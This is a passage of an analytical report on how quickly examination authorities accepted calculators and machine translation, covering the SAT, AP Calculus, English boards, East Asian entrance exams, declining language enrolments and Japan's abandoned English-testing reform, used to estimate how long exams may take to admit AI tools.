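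Even so, a lack of evidence explains little of the SAT's delay in allowing calculators. The serious doubts were about young children, and the SAT is for pupils in their last years of school. Even Saxon, the best-known opponent of calculators, accepted them in high school and perhaps junior high, according to the 1987 Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. The College Board took another seven years to allow them on the SAT.

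Broad surveys of classrooms also suggest that the research had limited influence. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, a 1997 British review by Foxman and Duffin, reports that an international study of 1980–82 found calculators had made a negligible difference to mathematics teaching in the 19 participating countries. In Kansas, few mathematics teachers regularly used them as learning tools in 1986, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). A 1992 article in a British teachers' journal called the calculator "A Failed Revolution", meaning that the revolution had never happened.

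### What calculators did to questions and scores

Until the 1990s, examiners lacked evidence of how calculators would affect the test itself. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which built the College Board's tests, had polled university mathematics departments (*A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers*), but their opinions could not establish how the questions would perform when students used calculators.

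ETS then ran an experiment with nearly 7,000 pupils from more than 400 high schools on calculus examinations from Advanced Placement (AP), the College Board's programme of university-level courses for school pupils. For one section, ETS wrote 40 questions that did not need a calculator and allowed about half of the pupils to use one. Morgan and Stevens (1991) report in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* that calculators substantially improved performance on only three of the 40, but that the questions ranked pupils less consistently when pupils had calculators.

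Pupils whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives scored higher than those with ordinary scientific calculators, including on the section that needed no calculator. Stronger pupils may have been more likely to own an advanced calculator, so the calculators may not have caused the whole difference.

*Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) found a similar problem with the SAT, where some questions measured quite different skills once candidates had calculators. If a question asks which of 5/8, 7/11 and 9/14 is the largest, a candidate without a calculator has to know how to compare fractions, but a candidate with one only has to do three divisions. Examiners would have to drop questions like this or accept that they now tested something else.

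Calculators also interfered with equating, the procedure that makes scores from two years' papers comparable. Because papers differ in difficulty, candidates in both years answer some of the same questions, called an anchor test. If this year's candidates do better on the anchor test, statisticians infer that they are more able than last year's.

Suppose that last year's candidates had no calculators and averaged 12 out of 20 on the anchor and 36 out of 60 on the main paper. This year's candidates are equally able, but with calculators they average 13 on the anchor and 39 on a new main paper. The statisticians infer from the anchor that this year's group is abler and would have averaged 39 on the old paper. They therefore treat the two papers as equally hard, and a 39 this year counts as a 39 last year. It should count as a 36, because the other three marks came from using a calculator.

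Dorans and Lawrence concluded that both groups must take the anchor under the same condition, either with calculators or without. In the example, two groups without calculators would both average 12, and the statisticians would correctly infer that the groups were equally able. The paper also describes a special equating study that could make the adjustment when the rules changed.

The technical obstacle was real, but it affected a minority of questions and statisticians knew how to deal with it. It could explain a few years of the SAT's delay, but not why the College Board took so long to start or why English examiners had allowed calculators in the 1970s.

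### Early permission in Britain, and permission withdrawn

By 1978, most English examination boards let candidates use calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds, according to Foxman and Duffin. In 1982 the Cockcroft Committee, a government inquiry into mathematics teaching, asked the boards to allow them for all pupils by 1985. England had several boards, and each could change its rules without waiting for a national decision, which may have helped calculators gain acceptance in examinations.

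Lessons changed much less than the rules. Cockcroft found that many teachers, even in secondary schools, resisted calculators. Some examination papers allowed them, but others still banned them. The Chartered College of Teaching's *The calculator in maths curriculum* quotes a 1982 official report, which found that schools often took an examination ban to mean that pupils could not use calculators at any point in the course. The equipment rule had a washback effect on teaching, even though schools could have used calculators in lessons and put them away before the examination.

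Graphic calculators, which draw the graph of a function, caused less trouble at A level, the examination that English pupils take at 18 for university entrance. Boards were mostly unworried as long as candidates could show they had cleared the memory, according to Oldknow's mid-1990s article *Memories of things to come*. Some new courses assumed that every pupil owned one. By then the argument was about calculators that could do algebra, and at least one board had a proposal for a pilot course that would allow them.

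England then partly reversed its policy. By 1997 the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in national tests and examinations, and Foxman and Duffin read this as official opinion turning against unrestricted use. The main worry was pupils' poor arithmetic, though England's scores in number had been low before most schools had calculators.

The College Board has reversed its policy on calculators in AP Calculus more than once. It allowed them in 1983 and banned them a year later, according to *Is AI the new calculator controversy* in the Lane Tech Champion, though the exact years are uncertain because the source is a student newspaper. The examination has required a graphing calculator for some of its questions since 1995, a date that is better established.

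The SAT had allowed calculators on all mathematics questions, but the paper version introduced in 2016 allowed them in only one of its two mathematics sections. The digital SAT that replaced it allows them throughout the mathematics section and includes a built-in calculator made by Desmos, according to a College Board policy sheet. Restrictions are still appearing elsewhere. From 2027, AP Biology candidates may no longer bring a handheld graphing calculator, according to College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy*, although they can use simpler models and a built-in scientific calculator.

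An exam authority that allows a tool can later ban it, sometimes quickly. For AP Calculus, the lag counted from 1976 is seven years if it ends when calculators were first permitted, in 1983, and nineteen if it ends when they were required, in 1995.

### Japan, China and South Korea

Japanese companies were among the first to make pocket calculators, and Canon announced its first model in Tokyo in April 1970. But Japanese schools made little use of them. Foxman and Duffin report that in the 1990s both Japan and South Korea kept calculators out of lessons until quite late in secondary school. In Japanese surveys, most of the people in favour of calculators were university professors.

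Neither country had an obvious reason to allow calculators quickly. South Korea came near the top of an international mathematics comparison in 1991, while England and the United States, with much more liberal rules, scored low in number. Saxon had already cited Japan in arguing against calculators in Chicago. But some countries that allowed calculators, such as France, also did well, and Foxman and Duffin found little or no correlation between calculator use and national results.

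Candidates for the Common Test and the Suneung still appear to work without calculators, as do gaokao candidates in most of China. Examiners can easily set such papers because they choose the numbers. The teachers Countryman and Wilson (1991) recalled in *Living in a Mathematical World* that, before calculators, American textbooks used 8, 27, 64 or 125 in cube-root problems to keep the arithmetic easy. An examination written this way can test quite advanced mathematics, and a calculator would add little. Skill in computing by hand can also keep its value as a signal.

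### How long each change took

Other examinations relaxed their calculator rules between 1982 and 1999. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which examines actuaries in the American insurance profession, first allowed calculators in 1982, but only non-programmable models, according to its *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*. Western Australia first allowed graphics calculators in all its mathematics examinations for university entrance in 1998 (Mueller and Forster, 1999). California State University allowed calculators in its mathematics placement test from January 1999 to bring it closer to the SAT, according to *Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction* in the Los Angeles Times.

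| Form of adoption | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most English boards allow calculators in some papers at 16 | 1976 | By 1978 | 2 years or less |
| American casualty actuaries' examinations first allow them | 1976 | 1982 | 6 years |
| AP Calculus first allows them, then withdraws permission | 1976 | About 1983 | About 7 years |
| Connecticut requires them in a state test | 1976 | 1986 | 10 years |
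| The SAT allows them | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |
| California State University's placement test allows them | 1976 | 1999 | 23 years |
| AP Calculus requires a graphing calculator | 1985 | 1995 | 10 years |
| Western Australia allows graphics calculators in all university entrance mathematics | 1985 | 1998 | 13 years |
| English secondary schools carefully integrate calculators into mathematics | 1976 | Not by 1997 | More than 20 years |
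| The Common Test and the Suneung, or their predecessors, allow calculators | 1976 | Apparently not yet | 50 years so far |

The lags for simple and scientific calculators start in 1976. Those for graphing calculators start in 1985, when Casio introduced the first one. These dates are approximate because prices fell at different times in different countries. Starting the graphing calculator lags in 1990, when Texas Instruments released its popular TI-81, would shorten each by five years.

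The technology was much the same in every row that starts in 1976, yet the lags range from about two years to fifty or more, so differences between institutions must account for most of the range. The California row also suggests that a change in one large examination can lead others to follow, even when people object. David Klein, a mathematician at the university's Northridge campus, said that calculators made no sense in a test that included multiplying a fraction by a whole number, when more than half of new students were failing the test.

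### Permission, requirement and teaching

In 1995 the College Board began requiring graphing calculators in both the AP Calculus course and the examination. Earlier papers had tested almost entirely whether pupils could apply rules to find derivatives and integrals. According to Digital Promise's *The Rise* (2019), the questions then moved towards testing whether pupils understood what they were doing, and teaching moved too. In England, where boards had mostly allowed calculators without requiring them, teachers could ignore them.

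Countryman and Wilson had argued that requiring calculators would be fairer than making them optional, because school districts would then have to supply them, whereas optional calculators would give an advantage to pupils who could afford good ones. Even when calculators are required, some models are more powerful than others. According to College Board's *AP Calculus Use of Graphing Calculators*, the committee that sets the examination says it cannot write a fair one if some candidates' calculators are far more powerful than others, so it limits which models they may bring. For many years it also barred calculators with typewriter-style keyboards, because candidates could have used them to copy out questions.

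Teachers needed a lot of help with graphing calculators. Franklin Demana and Bert Waits, mathematicians at Ohio State University, began by training 80 teachers in 1988. Ten years later they expected about 9,000 at some 300 courses in a single year. They admit in *Improving Student Understanding About Computational Processes, Problem Solving Techniques, and Proof* that they had underestimated the task. They had thought of calculators as a gradual reform, but most teachers found that they had to change their whole way of teaching.

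Texas Instruments paid for part of this training. Education Week (1991) reported that the company had also developed the TI-81 with teachers, and Everill describes how it built relationships with textbook publishers. Texas Instruments expected to sell millions of calculators, so it had good reason to do this work, which school systems had not done themselves. The company benefited, and schools still use its TI-84 Plus, which has barely changed since 2004.

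In *Calculating Success*, a more recent survey of American teachers by EdWeek Research Center, nearly three in four respondents agreed, completely or partly, that they had changed their classroom graphing tools to match the calculator built into their pupils' examinations. The survey also found that 91% of high school teachers used handheld calculators for instruction in early 2025, but it included only teachers whose pupils use calculators. Texas Instruments, which sells handhelds and competes with free online calculators, commissioned the survey, and the report uses the finding about graphing tools to argue that examinations should accommodate handhelds. That finding deserves some caution, but it fits what earlier research on washback would predict.

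Many American universities ban the graphing calculators that school examinations require, according to HuffPost's *The Common High-School Tool That's Banned In College*. David Bressoud, a mathematics professor at Macalester College, thinks large universities regard the devices as obsolete because their students have computers. If he is right, pupils spend years learning to use a machine that still matters mainly because examinations allow it.

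### How far the comparison with AI holds

The College Board republished Countryman and Wilson's article in 2023 with an introduction about ChatGPT. The introduction describes a "Great Calculator Panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, which now seems strange. It suggests that schools will come to accept AI as they accepted calculators, but does not mention the College Board's part in the delay.

Everill objects that the spread of calculators through American classrooms does not prove that the people who worried about them were wrong. We remember the technologies that succeeded and assume they had to succeed, which historians call survivorship bias. Everill thinks calculators succeeded because of particular political arguments and because Texas Instruments met the requests of teachers, who wanted training and did not want new machines every year. On this account, the graphing calculator suits examinations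 because it can do so little, and examiners allow twenty-year-old technology partly to keep candidates from using the internet or AI.

The lag table supports Everill on the main point. If calculators had been certain to enter examinations once they were good enough, Japan and South Korea would probably have admitted them by now. Everill is less convincing in suggesting that the argument about AI is different in kind because companies now sell tools for avoiding thought. Critics said much the same about calculators, and Saxon warned that young children would treat them as "a magic box".

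The bigger difference for timing is how much of the examination the machine can do. In the ETS experiment, a calculator substantially helped with three calculus questions out of 40, and examiners could replace those three. A chatbot that gets full marks on the Suneung would leave no questions that examiners could keep. Equating would be just as hard, because no anchor question would measure the same thing with the chatbot as without it, and the authority would probably have to start a new scale. Examiners could also accept calculators because an invigilator could check that a calculator's memory was empty.

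This suggests that authorities will take longer to allow general chatbots than they took to allow calculators, at least where they want the examination to keep ranking individual candidates. The SAT's eighteen-year delay would then be closer to a minimum than to a typical figure. It is not a firm minimum, however, since England took only two years, and examiners are under more pressure this time because pupils can use AI for nearly every subject.

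Many tests now run on computers, so examination authorities can do something they could not in 1976, which is supply the same tool to everyone and switch off the features they don't want. According to Desmos, the graphing calculator built into Connecticut's high school science test has images, folders and notes disabled. An authority could admit AI in the same piecemeal way, perhaps starting with a tool that only looks up words or checks a calculation. Such a tool would be much more like the calculators of 1994 than a chatbot is, and authorities might allow it much sooner.

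## Machine translation: optional language courses against examined English

Calculators could help with only a few questions in an advanced mathematics paper, but machine translation can do much of a written language examination. Pupils have had good free versions on their phones for about ten years. American college students can usually choose whether to study a foreign language, whereas pupils in Japan, China and South Korea generally need English to reach a good university. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of whether an entrance examination protects a subject from technology that can do the same work.

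### When translation became good enough

Computers translated text for decades before they did it well. Frey, an economic historian at the University of Oxford, traces machine translation to an IBM machine in 1954. Babel Fish offered free translation online from 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006, using statistical learning from large collections of translated text, and became a phone app in 2010.

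The results were still poor for Japanese. Tom Gally, an American translator who taught at the University of Tokyo, said in the Inquirer's *Can AI replace English education?* (2017) that people had used such software in place of a dictionary, not to understand or write longer texts. In autumn 2016 Google switched to neural machine translation. Minoru Etoh, who ran a Japanese competitor called Mirai Translate, said quality had improved from 3.5 to 4.5 on a five-grade scale, where 4 meant a little strange but understandable and 5 meant human quality.

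Mirai Translate announced a neural translation system in June 2017. In the company's tests, the system translated business Japanese into English more accurately than people who had scored 900 out of 990 on TOEIC, an English test that many Japanese employers use. The company had not expected the system to do so well and had recruited nobody with a higher score. DeepL, a German company, launched its translator the same year and added Japanese in 2020.

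Gally thought neural translation often produced better English than Japanese students could write unaided. It was weak on conversation, novels and song lyrics, and it could make mistakes such as calling a sister born in 2000 the "younger sister" of someone born in 2001. He expected such errors to disappear in time.

Large language models have since removed many of them. A Chinese education portal quoted in Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign language majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills* (2025) says AI translation is over 95% accurate at 1% of the cost of a human translator. "Accuracy" could mean several things, so examination results are a better measure for schools. By that measure, AI has little left to improve in reading, since the free version of ChatGPT answered every English reading question that a reporter gave it from the Suneung held in November 2026.

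2016 is therefore a reasonable date for when machine translation could handle reading and writing ordinary formal English. About 2025 fits better for a whole examination paper with comprehension questions, as it does for the Common Test. Live conversation came later still. Inoue (2025) wrote in *Things to Consider for the Future of English Education* that AI let people follow an English meeting but could not yet handle instant exchanges.

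### What happened to the value of languages

The strongest evidence that translation software reduced the value of language skills comes from the United States. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared faster and slower uptake of Google Translate across 695 local labour markets from 2010, when the app came out. They measured use by how much people in each area searched Google for Google Translate, and compared this with local data on translators' jobs and wages and with millions of job adverts.

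A simple comparison could mislead. If an area lost much of its export business, companies there might hire fewer translators and use the free app for what little translation remained. The app would then appear to have caused job losses that were really due to the lost exports. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much an area uses the app but can affect translators' jobs only through that use. This method keeps only the differences in app use that the instrument can account for. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect where there should be none.

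Areas that used Google Translate more had fewer jobs for translators and interpreters, and Frey estimates that about 28,000 more of these jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. Two summaries of the research, Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025) and Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), report that translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less for each small increase in use, which Coconote gives as 1%.

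Demand for languages fell in other jobs too. In areas with heavy use of machine translation, significantly fewer job adverts asked for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering, which Frey attributes to technical staff having more complex conversations.

Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate replacing translators*, a blog post from a company that sells translation technology, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while large companies buy translation through suppliers and long contracts. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but measuring business use badly would normally make a real effect harder to find, and would not by itself create the appearance of one.

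Other figures suggest that the early effect was modest. American jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, according to Michigan Public (2024). This is compatible with Frey's estimate, which counts jobs that were never created. Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* found little change in the number of adverts for translators between 2015 and 2019. Freelancers were affected sooner. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Yilmaz and colleagues that compared language pairs as Google Translate reached them at different times and found 13–20% fewer transactions for routine translations.

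Large language models have hurt translators more than earlier machine translation did. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with freelancers in construction design and found that ChatGPT's release cut the translators' earnings by an average of 29.7%. By 2026, translators' share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Many remaining translators now correct machine drafts. One subtitle translator said an agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change.

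The American studies measure demand for foreign languages in a country where most people already speak English, so they do not establish how valuable English is to a Japanese or Chinese graduate. OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) found that English was the language employers sought most in job adverts and that about half of managerial or professional vacancies called for it.

### Where students can choose

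Few American college students have to study a foreign language for long. Only 11% of colleges require one at an intermediate level or above, according to *Ivory Tower of Babel* (2026), a report by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni. Enrolment therefore falls quickly when students lose interest.

The latest census by the Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents American language and literature teachers, found 29.3% fewer enrolments in languages other than English in 2021 than at the 2009 peak, Inside Higher Ed reported. The decline began before Google switched to neural translation, so that improvement in translation software cannot have started it. *Enrollments in Languages Other than English* (Looney and Lusin, 2019) reports that enrolment had already fallen by 9.2% in the three years to the 2016 census, which was taken just as Google was making the switch.

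| Period | Change in enrolment | Average change per year | Net loss of language programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | −6.6% | −1.7% | 1 |
| 2013–2016 | −9.2% | −3.2% | 651 |
| 2016–2021 | −16.6% | −3.6% | 961 |

The first enrolment figure is calculated from the other two and the total. If enrolment had kept falling at its 2013–2016 rate, it would have dropped by about 15% between 2016 and 2021. It actually dropped by 16.6%, which leaves less than two percentage points to attribute to neural translation and the pandemic together. Colleges also closed programmes slightly more slowly after 2016, at about 190 a year instead of 217. The number of American students fell by 8% over the same five years, which probably accounts for a good part of the drop in language enrolment.

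Machine translation may have had an effect earlier, since the decline began around the time the Google Translate app came out, and Frey and Llanos-Paredes found employers losing interest in languages after 2010. But the decline also began during a deep recession. Paula Krebs, the MLA's executive director, blames lost government funding for much of it, and ACTA reports that the federal government cut the Department of Education's budget for international programmes and language studies by 40% in 2011. Languages are also expensive to teach. Andrew Piper, a professor at McGill University in Canada, told Inside Higher Ed in 2024 that language classes there have to stay at 20 to 30 students, while an introductory chemistry lecture can have more than 100.

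Differences between languages give more support to the idea that machine translation reduced enrolments. German enrolments fell by a third between 2016 and 2021, French by 23% and Spanish by 18%, but Japanese by only 4.6%. Etoh had said in 2017 that software could translate French and Spanish into English well before it could translate Japanese, so students may have left the languages that machines translated best. Korean complicates this pattern somewhat. Its enrolments rose by 38.3%, which the head of the Korean programme at the University of Kansas attributed partly to Korean pop music and television.

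The pattern is less uniform in Britain and Australia. Kohli's *When translation is instant, does language learning still matter* cites a British Academy analysis in which degrees in a single language declined most sharply and joint degrees held up better. In Australia, a 2025 study called university language teaching "relatively vigorous" overall, though some universities had dropped languages or no longer offered a full degree in them. Joseph Lo Bianco, an emeritus professor at the University of Melbourne, thinks funding and system design explain the overall trend better than AI does.

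All the American enrolment figures predate ChatGPT. The Modern Language Association's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* gives autumn 2024 as the planned start of data collection for the next census, which would be the first to cover students who had language models from the start of their courses. Until those results are available, the American decline is good evidence that optional courses can shrink quickly, but rather weak evidence that translation software was the cause.

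### Where English is on the examination

In Japan, pupils have kept studying English, and some now face an English test earlier. Private junior high schools select children of about 12 by examination, usually in Japanese, arithmetic, science and social studies. English papers used to be mainly for children who had lived abroad. 西岡 (2026) reports in *｢4教科だけで手一杯なのに英語も？｣ "中受"で英語入試が広がる納得の理由* that English tests for ordinary applicants are increasing rapidly. The schools introducing them include Toshimagaoka, Shoei and Keio Shonan Fujisawa, and a child with Grade 3 in Eiken, an English test used in Japan, already has some very selective schools to choose from.

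These schools made the change about ten years after software began to translate Japanese well, and no ministry required it. They may want pupils who will do well in university entrance examinations six years later, or they may be competing for families who have already paid for English lessons. Either way, they evidently do not think translation software has made an English mark worthless. The mark can also signal ability and family support, even if the child never needs the language.

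In 2017, Gally observed that everyone in Japan studied English for many years but few people used it, and that advanced translation software could meet many of the practical needs for it. Gally suggested that learning to use the software might be more practical for many people than studying English for eight or twelve years, and listed entrance examinations among the reasons people studied it. In the following years, the education ministry tried to change how universities tested English, but it aimed to increase speaking and writing, not to reduce the amount of English.

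English has also kept its place in China's gaokao. The three compulsory subjects are Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, each worth 150 marks. Candidates may choose another language, such as Japanese or Russian, but most take English. South Korea still tests English in the Suneung. None of these three examinations has dropped English or allowed translation software since 2016, a lag of at least ten years so far.

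### Chinese universities after the gaokao

China offers a fairer comparison than the United States because it treats English differently at school and at university. Pupils need English for the gaokao, but university students choose whether to major in it, and universities can open or close those majors.

China's education ministry lists 109 universities that discontinued language majors between 2018 and 2022, according to Asia News Network. Of these, 26 dropped Japanese, 21 dropped English and 10 dropped Korean. The University of Science and Technology of China, one of the country's best, ended its English major in 2023. In May 2024 the University of Jinan stopped admitting students to nine majors, including Korean and German, and Shenyang Aerospace University paused ten, including English.

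Most of the ministry's list predates ChatGPT, so language models cannot explain that part. The number of universities teaching languages rose from 200 to over 600 between 1999 and 2010, and many of the new programmes probably depended on a boom that ended. In 2021 the government restricted private tutoring, which had employed many English graduates. Wu Peng, a dean at Jiangsu University, blames both that restriction and AI, but thinks the biggest failing was training more than 100,000 graduates a year who had little to offer except the language. In 2023, 76.8% of language graduates found work, 5.6 percentage points below the national average.

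Universities also teach English to students of every other subject, usually as a compulsory course, and AI is changing this teaching more directly. In July 2026, Sun and Luo reported in *遭AI“砸场”，大学英语如何突围？* (2026) that two classes of Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology's 2026 intake would take courses in cross-cultural communication from that autumn instead of the traditional compulsory English course. The news led many people online to ask whether university English was finished.

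Students in the pilot still have to take English courses in reading, writing, listening and speaking, at a level that suits them, and can then choose others such as scientific communication or advanced translation. AI takes over routine practice in vocabulary and grammar, which leaves teachers more time for discussion and cultural analysis. A single final paper used to decide most of the grade, but marks now depend on classwork, projects, simulated international meetings and AI-assisted assessment. Li Ji, who heads the university's English centre, says the aim is not to reduce English. If the pilot goes well, the university will extend it to all students.

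Other universities have changed more gradually. Sichuan University now puts more weight on academic English for research, and Beihang University has added global competence and telling China's story abroad. A teacher in Guangzhou told Sun and Luo that almost all students now use AI for English homework, so lessons have moved from translating a text to judging an AI translation of it. One student's AI-written business email, for example, had almost perfect grammar but sounded too stiff for an English-speaking client.

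It took a Chinese university ten years from 2016 to replace the standard course for two classes, or about three years from the arrival of good free chatbots in 2023. The three-year figure is probably more relevant, since teachers and students attribute the change to chatbots rather than Google Translate.

### Do courses outside entrance examinations move first?

The order of events in China suggests that optional language courses change sooner than examined English. Universities began closing language majors within a few years of the arrival of neural translation, and they redesigned some compulsory courses after chatbots arrived. The gaokao, which students take before entering these courses, still tests English as before. In another early case, Bar-Ilan University in Israel closed its translation department in 2026, as Weinreb (2026) reported in *אפקט ה-AI*.

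A likely reason is that an optional course can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Students choose something else, the course loses money, and a dean closes it. Pupils preparing for the gaokao cannot drop English, so low interest does not reduce enrolment. Someone would have to persuade the ministry to remove the subject, against the wishes of English teachers, publishers and families who have already paid for years of lessons.

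English must also have survived in the examinations partly because it is more useful than French or German, given how many employers ask for it. Its usefulness does not explain, however, why Chinese universities dropped English majors. The language was just as useful to those students, but no entrance examination depended on the degree. But Wu says that English majors lose jobs to graduates in other fields who also speak good English. Employers may still want the language and no longer want specialists in it. If so, the loss of these majors is a poor guide to what would happen if the gaokao dropped English.

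University examinations are only one of the things keeping English in Japanese and Chinese schools. Lessons are compulsory, so pupils would still have to attend them if universities stopped testing the subject. The examinations probably matter most for how hard pupils work at English and how many hours they spend on it outside school.

Language courses that responded early have usually shrunk rather than changed how they teach. Some American universities, however, have brought AI into their teaching. Purdue University lets students in introductory Spanish courses use AI when they write essays, and Arizona State University has been building chatbots for conversation practice, according to Inside Higher Ed. Jen William, who runs Purdue's school of languages, had feared at first that administrators would use ChatGPT as an excuse to cut courses. In this report, Purdue and Shenzhen are cases of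 integration, while closing a department is a judgement about the value of the skill. Both happen sooner when no entrance examination stands in the way, but they should be forecast separately.

### Whether to learn English when software can translate

People who defend language learning often argue that translation software makes mistakes that only someone who knows the language can catch. Gally concluded that nobody should use it for a language they cannot read. The argument was strong in 2017 but has weakened as the mistakes have become rarer. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the software's output. The argument also supports learning to read English well more than learning to write it, since checking a text takes less skill than composing one.

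Inoue similarly argues that careful readers will keep an advantage because AI summaries miss short passages that carry a lot of meaning. He cited AI's difficulty with reading comprehension in entrance examinations, but that evidence is out of date now that AI has scored full marks on the Suneung. His broader point may still hold for literature and for the long essays that ChatGPT continues to do badly.

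Another argument is that translation does not replace conversation. William told Kohli that "Life doesn't come with subtitles", and gave negotiations and diplomacy as examples. Marion Sadoux, who teaches languages at Oxford, had a shoulder scan in a foreign hospital ten years ago, and the interpreter just held up a phone with the diagnosis on it. Sadoux's *Languages, AI and the Future of Translation* cites a January 2026 report in which three British bodies for translators and translation companies argue that AI strengthens the case for language degrees. Those bodies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, most people would rather hear bad news about their health from a person who can talk to them.

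Some defenders give reasons other than usefulness. Toshihide Nakayama, vice-president of Tokyo University of Foreign Studies, described the choice of words as a basis for identity in *AI時代に外国語を学ぶ理由とは* (Asahi Shimbun Globe+, 2023). Gally also allowed for this kind of reason, since comparing English with Japanese teaches pupils about their own language and society, but noted that Chinese, Korean or Spanish would do equally well, so this reason cannot justify making nearly everyone study English.

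Philipp Koehn, who works on machine translation at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the technology could make people more or less likely to learn a language. It lets strangers start talking, and the awkwardness of talking through a machine may then persuade them to learn the language. But when the software is good enough, years of study seem less worthwhile. Lo Bianco adds that English speakers can stay monolingual, while everyone else still has to learn English.

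Japanese pupils seem to divide as Koehn describes. In *English Language Education Coexisting with Machine Translation*, Sato (2023) surveyed 166 students, grouped into three levels by their English results, and 123 full-time schoolteachers. The strongest students tended to think that English mattered as a foundation for using machine translation. The middle group thought it less important, and the weakest found it only "vaguely necessary". The weakest students also objected least to using the software, and Sato worries that they could use it to avoid learning English.

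Teachers were significantly more resistant to machine translation than students were. We cannot determine from the survey how much of that resistance examinations cause, and a teacher may dislike the software simply because it does pupils' homework. But an examination that bans translation software gives teachers a good argument against relying on it, at least with pupils who hope to enter a selective university. The argument is much less persuasive to the weakest pupils, who may not expect to sit a difficult English paper and already have the software on their phones.

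## Japan's English-testing reform: a planned change that failed

While translation software improved, the Japanese government was trying to make entrance examinations test speaking and writing in English as well as reading and listening. The attempt shows that an examination can be slow to change even when the government wants to change it. Speaking tests had existed for decades, so the reform needed no new technology, but the government gave up after almost eight years of work, and the Common Test still has no speaking section.

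### From proposal to withdrawal

The push for reform came from politicians. In April 2013, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted about 30 universities to require a minimum score in TOEFL or a similar test, according to 黒川 (2023), *大学入試改革における英語民間試験活用見送りの経緯*. A government council called for an overhaul of university admissions on 31 October 2013. On 22 December 2014, the education ministry's advisory council recommended that a new national examination cover all four English skills, either with its own questions or through private tests, according to *大学入試改革の現状について* by the ministry (文部科学省). The ministry aimed to start in the 2020 school year.

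A group of experts and officials then worked on the details, at first in private. On 13 July 2017 the ministry published its plan. Candidates would choose among private English tests, which eventually numbered seven and included Eiken, GTEC, IELTS and TOEFL. They could submit up to two results from April to December of their last school year. The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, which runs the Common Test, would send these results to universities. The Center's own English paper would continue until at least the 2023 school year. The Common Test would also gain a few written-answer questions in Japanese and mathematics.

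That November, national universities agreed to require all their general applicants to take both the private tests and the Center's English exam. In early 2018, Tohoku University surveyed high schools that send it many applicants, and only 8.3% supported the policy (倉元 and 宮本, 2020, *大学入試における英語認定試験の利用に対する高校側の意見 (2)*).

Opposition grew in 2019. In a survey by the national association of high school principals, about 70% wanted the government to postpone the new system, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Concern is growing over Japan's new standardized university entrance exam system* (2019). The article comes from the Communist Party's newspaper, which opposed the reform, but the figure is consistent with the association's requests to the ministry, in July to resolve schools' worries and in September to postpone the tests. As of 3 September, seven months before candidates could start taking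 the tests, the National Center had signed agreements with only three of the six organisations involved, according to 文部科学省's *「大学入試英語4技能評価ワーキンググループ」（第6回）* (2019).

Koichi Hagiuda became education minister the following week. On 24 October a television presenter asked him whether richer candidates would be able to take more practice tests. Hagiuda compared this to attending a cram school and said that candidates should compete "in accordance with their standing" (translation from Salusbury, 2020, *Japan postpones new tests*). Many people thought he was accepting that poor and rural pupils would be at a disadvantage, and he apologised.

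Hagiuda postponed the English tests on 1 November, the day candidates were due to begin applying for the identity numbers they needed. The minister's letter to candidates, *受験生をはじめとした高校生、保護者の皆様へ* (萩生田, 2019), carries that date, although 黒川 dates the announcement to 31 October. In the letter, he apologised for breaking a promise and set a new target of the 2024 school year. On 17 December he also dropped the written-answer questions.

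An expert panel then met 28 times. On 8 July 2021 it recommended that the Common Test should include neither private English tests nor written answers. The ministry formally cancelled the 2017 plan on 30 July, according to 国立大学協会 (2021), the association of national universities.

### How much the minister's remark mattered

Some newspapers blamed the television interview for the plan's collapse eight days later. 黒川 checked this explanation against the records of the Diet, Japan's parliament. On 29 October, five days after the interview, Hagiuda still intended to go ahead. The next day, opposition members of a Diet committee questioned him at length about fees, test centres and marking. Hagiuda conceded that a candidate applying to several universities might have to pay for more than one kind of test, and said he might have to reconsider if the confusion got worse.

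黒川 concludes that the minister gave up because the system was not ready, and would have done so sooner or later whatever he had said on television. One committee session is not enough to establish this. A minister who had just apologised was in a poor position to resist his critics, as 黒川 partly accepts. That evening 時事通信's *英語民間試験に延期論=政権、混乱拡大を懸念* (2019) reported that senior LDP figures wanted a delay because the system was badly worked out, and that the government was worried about public opinion.

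Later events are better evidence for 黒川's conclusion. The ministry's new target was 2024, and the panel had a year and a half to find a workable design without an imminent examination, but it found none. The remark probably determined when the plan collapsed, but the plan's flaws were enough to make it fail anyway.

### Fees and travel

Everyone who takes the Common Test answers the same questions on the same day, usually at a university within reach. Under the new plan, the cost of the English test and the distance to it would have depended on which test candidates took and where they lived. Universities would have received only two results for each candidate, but families with money could have paid for as many practice attempts as they liked.

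The ministry asked the test organisations to charge poor candidates less. The discounts ranged from 5% to 45%, according to the panel's final report, *大学入試のあり方に関する検討会議 提言* (文部科学省, 2021). One test had more centres than the Common Test, but others had far fewer. Organisations were supposed to offer their tests in every prefecture, but where demand was low they could serve several prefectures together, as long as they held the test in at least ten places nationwide.

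A concession for poor pupils would have helped few of them. Candidates who could prove financial hardship could have reused a result from the previous school year, but only if they had reached B1, the third-lowest of six levels on a European scale of language ability. In the ministry's discussions, participants had estimated that about 70% of candidates were at A1, the lowest level.

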